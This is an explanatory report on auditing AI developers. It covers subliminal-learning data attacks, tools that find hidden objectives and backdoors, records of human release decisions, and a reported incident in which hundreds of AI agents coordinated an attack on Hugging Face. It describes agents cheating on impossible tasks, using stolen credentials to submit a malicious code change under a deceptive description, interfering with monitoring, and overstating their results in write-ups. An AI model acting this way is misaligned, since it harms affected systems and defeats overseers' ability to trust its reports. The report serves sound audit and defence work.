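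Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model learned from it. The attack survived 11 defences that tried to clean the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Knowing exactly how the attack worked didn't help the defenders filter it out.

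Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small add-on, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened without the system prompt used in training. In one experiment, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA. Researchers still don't know how often it happens in frontier training.

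Even so, it gives an auditor a reason to check the data's origin as well as its contents. A company's new model may share a base with the older model that wrote its training data. A reader who sees only the number sequences cannot tell that a model with a tendency to cheat produced them. A lineage record would name that model and its base. If the company later discovered that a checkpoint had been cheating, it could use the record to find every model trained on that checkpoint's output and test those first.

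### How far better tools can help

Defenders have made progress on this problem too. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the instruction that best explains a dataset. Their software first finds a string of numbers that, used in place of a system prompt, makes the data as likely as possible. It then has the model put those numbers into words. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. In those main tests, however, each dataset came entirely from one biased teacher. Finding a small biased portion of a frontier developer's data would probably be much harder.

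*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in the student model's weights, without the training data. An auditor would still need at least one earlier checkpoint, the base model, to compare with the student.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into text, may be the most broadly useful tool. One copy of the model writes an explanation of some internal activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct that activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic has used the tool in pre-release audits. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

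The explanations can be wrong. They sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, which an auditor can check, but similar errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the words are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an artificial test in which the two copies developed private codes that used false wording to carry the information needed for the reconstruction.

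Newer work addresses some of these weaknesses. An auditor may receive a fine-tuned model that has no such tool of its own. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied tools made for the original models to copies that had learned to conceal a secret word. The tools' explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reported fewer false claims and better results on auditing tasks, although training the tool for longer sometimes worsened its results on those tasks.

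Researchers can also sometimes remove what they find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two models. The researchers isolated the internal activity linked to each objective and stopped the behaviour completely by suppressing that activity. But they already had prompts that brought the behaviour out, and finding such prompts is often the hardest part of an audit.

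An auditor who plans to rely on such tools could first measure how much they miss on the developer's own model. The developer would plant 20 behaviours in separate copies of the model, using several training methods, and the auditor would search for them without being told what they were. An auditor who found all 20 could be 95% confident of missing fewer than about 14% of behaviours like those. The auditor could still miss a backdoor hidden with cryptography, or a trait that nobody thought to plant.

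## Tracing human decisions and work done by AI agents

An auditor who finds a flaw in a finished model can't tell from the weights whether anyone at the company knew about it before release. Training records may show that engineers abandoned one run and continued another, but they rarely show why, who disagreed, or how seriously the engineers took a bad test result. An auditor has to reconstruct these judgements from documents, people's memories and, increasingly, the transcripts of AI agents.

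### Documents, messages and interviews

A release checklist shows which steps a company requires before release and who confirmed each one. But staff may tick every box just before release, and a tick beside "safeguards tested" doesn't show what the testers found. The auditor should ask for the checklist's edit history, which shows when each person ticked each box, and for the result of each step.

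Minutes show who attended a meeting and what they decided, but they are usually written up afterwards and can reduce a long argument to "the committee discussed cyber risk". The slides shown at the meeting are often more useful. Memos that justify a decision need particular care, because someone writing in June can defend a May release with good reasons that nobody considered in May. If the company adds a hash of each document to a tamper-evident log, the auditor can at least confirm that the document existed by the date its hash was logged.

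Messages tend to be franker because people send them while they are still making up their minds, but they are easy to misread out of context, and some are deleted. In 2023, a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats relevant to a lawsuit by Epic Games. Many of those chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. An auditor should find out early how long the company keeps messages and ask it to suspend automatic deletion.

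An exception is permission to skip or postpone a required step. One person has to request it and another has to approve it, so the request usually contains names and a reason. If a developer granted no exceptions all year, its staff may have followed every rule, or they may have skipped steps without asking.

Companies can withhold some of this material because it contains legal advice. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds a document for this reason generally has to describe it without revealing the advice. An auditor could ask for a similar list of withheld documents, with their dates, authors and recipients. If a lawyer attended every meeting about one risk and the company withheld all the notes, readers of the audit need to know that.

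Signed papers can also hide a disagreement that interviews would reveal. On the night before the Challenger disaster in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled them after a private discussion and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

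The auditor should interview people separately and, before showing them any documents, ask what they knew at the time of the decision. Colleagues interviewed together tend to settle on one version of events. Even honest people remember having more doubts than they did about a decision that turned out badly, so a message from the time is better evidence of their doubts than a recollection six months later.

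The people who objected most strongly may have left the company. In 2024, OpenAI dropped agreements under which former employees who criticised it risked losing shares they had already earned. An audit contract should let the auditor contact former staff and free them to discuss the decision. Some will have a grudge, and others will still own shares, so the auditor has to check what they say too.

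### One release decision, from threshold to sign-off

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of difficult network attacks. The developer releases a model on May 12 without those safeguards. The auditor puts the records in chronological order.

| Date | Record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Safety policy | The company set the 20% threshold before the tests |
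| May 4 | Evaluation of checkpoint A | The model completed 34 of 200 tasks (17%), with up to 5 million tokens per attempt |
| May 6 | Message from a tester to the head of safety | With up to 20 million tokens, it completed 12 of 50 tasks (24%) |
| May 7 | Exception | The head of safety let the team postpone a full test at the higher limit until after the launch |
| May 8 | Slides and minutes of the release meeting | The slides gave only the 17% result, and the minutes put cyber risk "below threshold" |
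| May 9 | Sign-off | Three executives approved checkpoint A |
| May 10 | Training log | Engineers trained the model a little more to fix a fault, which produced checkpoint B |
| May 12 | Deployment log | Customers received checkpoint B |
| May 20 | Risk memo | The author wrote that the company had considered higher token limits and found them unrealistic |

Neither test shows conclusively whether the model crossed the 20% threshold. The first result, 17%, has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so it is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold. The second, 24%, is less than one standard error above it, since its standard error is about 6 points. The tester's message was a good reason to run the full test, which the exception then postponed.

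In separate interviews, two of the executives say they never heard about the 24% result. The third remembers the head of safety mentioning it as people were leaving. The head of safety says 50 tasks were too few to justify raising the result in the meeting. That view is defensible, but she didn't write down her reasoning at the time.

The auditor can report that the company stayed below its threshold on the main test, that the slides left out a relevant result, and that nobody approved the checkpoint customers received. The May 20 memo is weak evidence of what anyone considered on May 8. The auditor can't establish whether the head of safety thought the sample was too small or was worried about the launch date, and should report her explanation and state that no record from the time confirms it.

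For real models, the public sees only parts of such a sequence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that on August 7 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, in the training work the report analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. An auditor could check figures like these against the job logs to confirm that the restriction took effect, without relying on anyone's memory. OpenAI did not publish who made the decision or whether anyone had argued for acting sooner.

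Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google first gave the model to trusted cyber defenders, without its cyber guardrails, and planned to give it to developers, businesses and consumers later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers its threshold assessments and independent outside tests. An auditor would want to know who approved this order of release and which results they had seen when they approved it.

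### How much of the work AI agents do

Many smaller decisions now involve AI agents. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's securities filing. In the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

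According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over roughly the first half of the year.

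Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The three companies measure different things, so we can't tell from these figures which of them relies most on AI. But the figures do show that an auditor who interviewed only people would miss much of the work at any of them.

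AI agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article on METR's May risk report. METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents did.

### When agents write both the code and the explanation

People can't carefully read code that arrives 45 times as fast as before. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now, a colleague who reads 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to review each day's work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. Nobody could read everything that this much AI use produces.

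A company may therefore have a human approval on file for every change even though nobody really reviewed most of them. The auditor can compare the length of each change with how long the reviewer had it open. If someone approved 2,000 lines in 40 seconds, the approval is very weak evidence that they reviewed the change. With the company's permission, the auditor could also plant harmless faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

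The reasons for a change may exist only in an agent's transcript. Suppose an agent is monitoring a training run overnight when the model's error suddenly rises. The agent restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint and skips a batch of data. The training log will show both actions, but only the transcript might show whether the agent thought the batch was corrupt or was trying to meet a deadline in its instructions. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who arrives after that can't find out why the agent acted. Each entry in the log should therefore link to the transcript and to the person who gave the agent its task.

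Agents also write summaries of their own work, and these can be wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

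Epoch already knew how well the human method worked, so it could compare the results with that. A safety team that asks an agent whether a new safeguard works may have no such comparison, and a manager may copy the agent's optimistic summary into the release slides. The auditor should recalculate important figures from the raw results and ask for the experiments that the summary left out.

Companies also use models to judge the work. OpenAI's September figures on task success came from an AI classifier and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic's 26% estimate used ratings from its own models. These methods may be reasonable for tracking a trend, but a model that grades another model's work could make the same mistakes. An auditor could ask people to grade a random sample and check how often their grades differ from the model's.

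### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an unusually large test of how much investigators could learn from agents' records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Investigators from METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

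With these records, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and began looking for ways to cheat.

The transcripts also corrected an early account of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported in July that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, but METR found that they seemed to want mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Server logs alone would probably not have revealed this, because an intruder might open the same files for either purpose.

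The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which transcripts they had. At first they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, but it was usually the name of an agent that coordinated many of the others.

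METR then checked whether the larger set was complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of that activity. Other auditors could use this check wherever two sets of records cover the same events.

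The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why a large group of agents stopped at once early on July 12. Some agents had also communicated in other places, though probably not much. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board, but checking it was outside the agreed scope.

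The investigators could not read all this material themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 in free credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one of the studied agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

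GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any. METR thought that people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. An auditor in the same position could ask models from two other companies to analyse the same transcripts separately, then read the transcripts themselves wherever the two analyses disagree.

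In July, before the investigation began, METR wanted companies to log incidents of this kind systematically, and independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder reported it, with the access the investigators had in August.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators had in August |
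|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
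| Ideally, tests that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigation therefore explained much about what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how training had made them willing to do it. An auditor tracing the model's development would need the last two rows most.

### Whether agents leave better records than people

Some of this evidence is better than anything an auditor could get about people. By their third visit, the METR investigators could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, and could often read the agent's reasoning from just before it wrote the message. No such record exists of the executives' thinking on May 8. A company that moves work from people to agents could therefore become easier to audit.

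Auditors can also rerun an agent's decision, unlike a person's. Suppose an agent wrote that it continued a training run because a safety test had passed. If the company kept the model and its inputs, an auditor could remove the test result from those inputs and rerun the decision 50 times. If the agent still continued training in 48 of them, the test result probably had little effect on its choice. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could not rerun the main model's decisions because they had no access to it.

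The advantage also depends on the company keeping complete transcripts where agents can't change them. Agents have sometimes interfered with monitoring, and METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. Someone also has to read the transcripts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack.

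Agents' records are fullest for routine work such as writing code and monitoring runs. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Auditors still depend mostly on minutes, messages and interviews to find out why a company released a model. If an agent prepared the summary for the release meeting, auditors should compare the summary with the original results before asking the executives what they knew.
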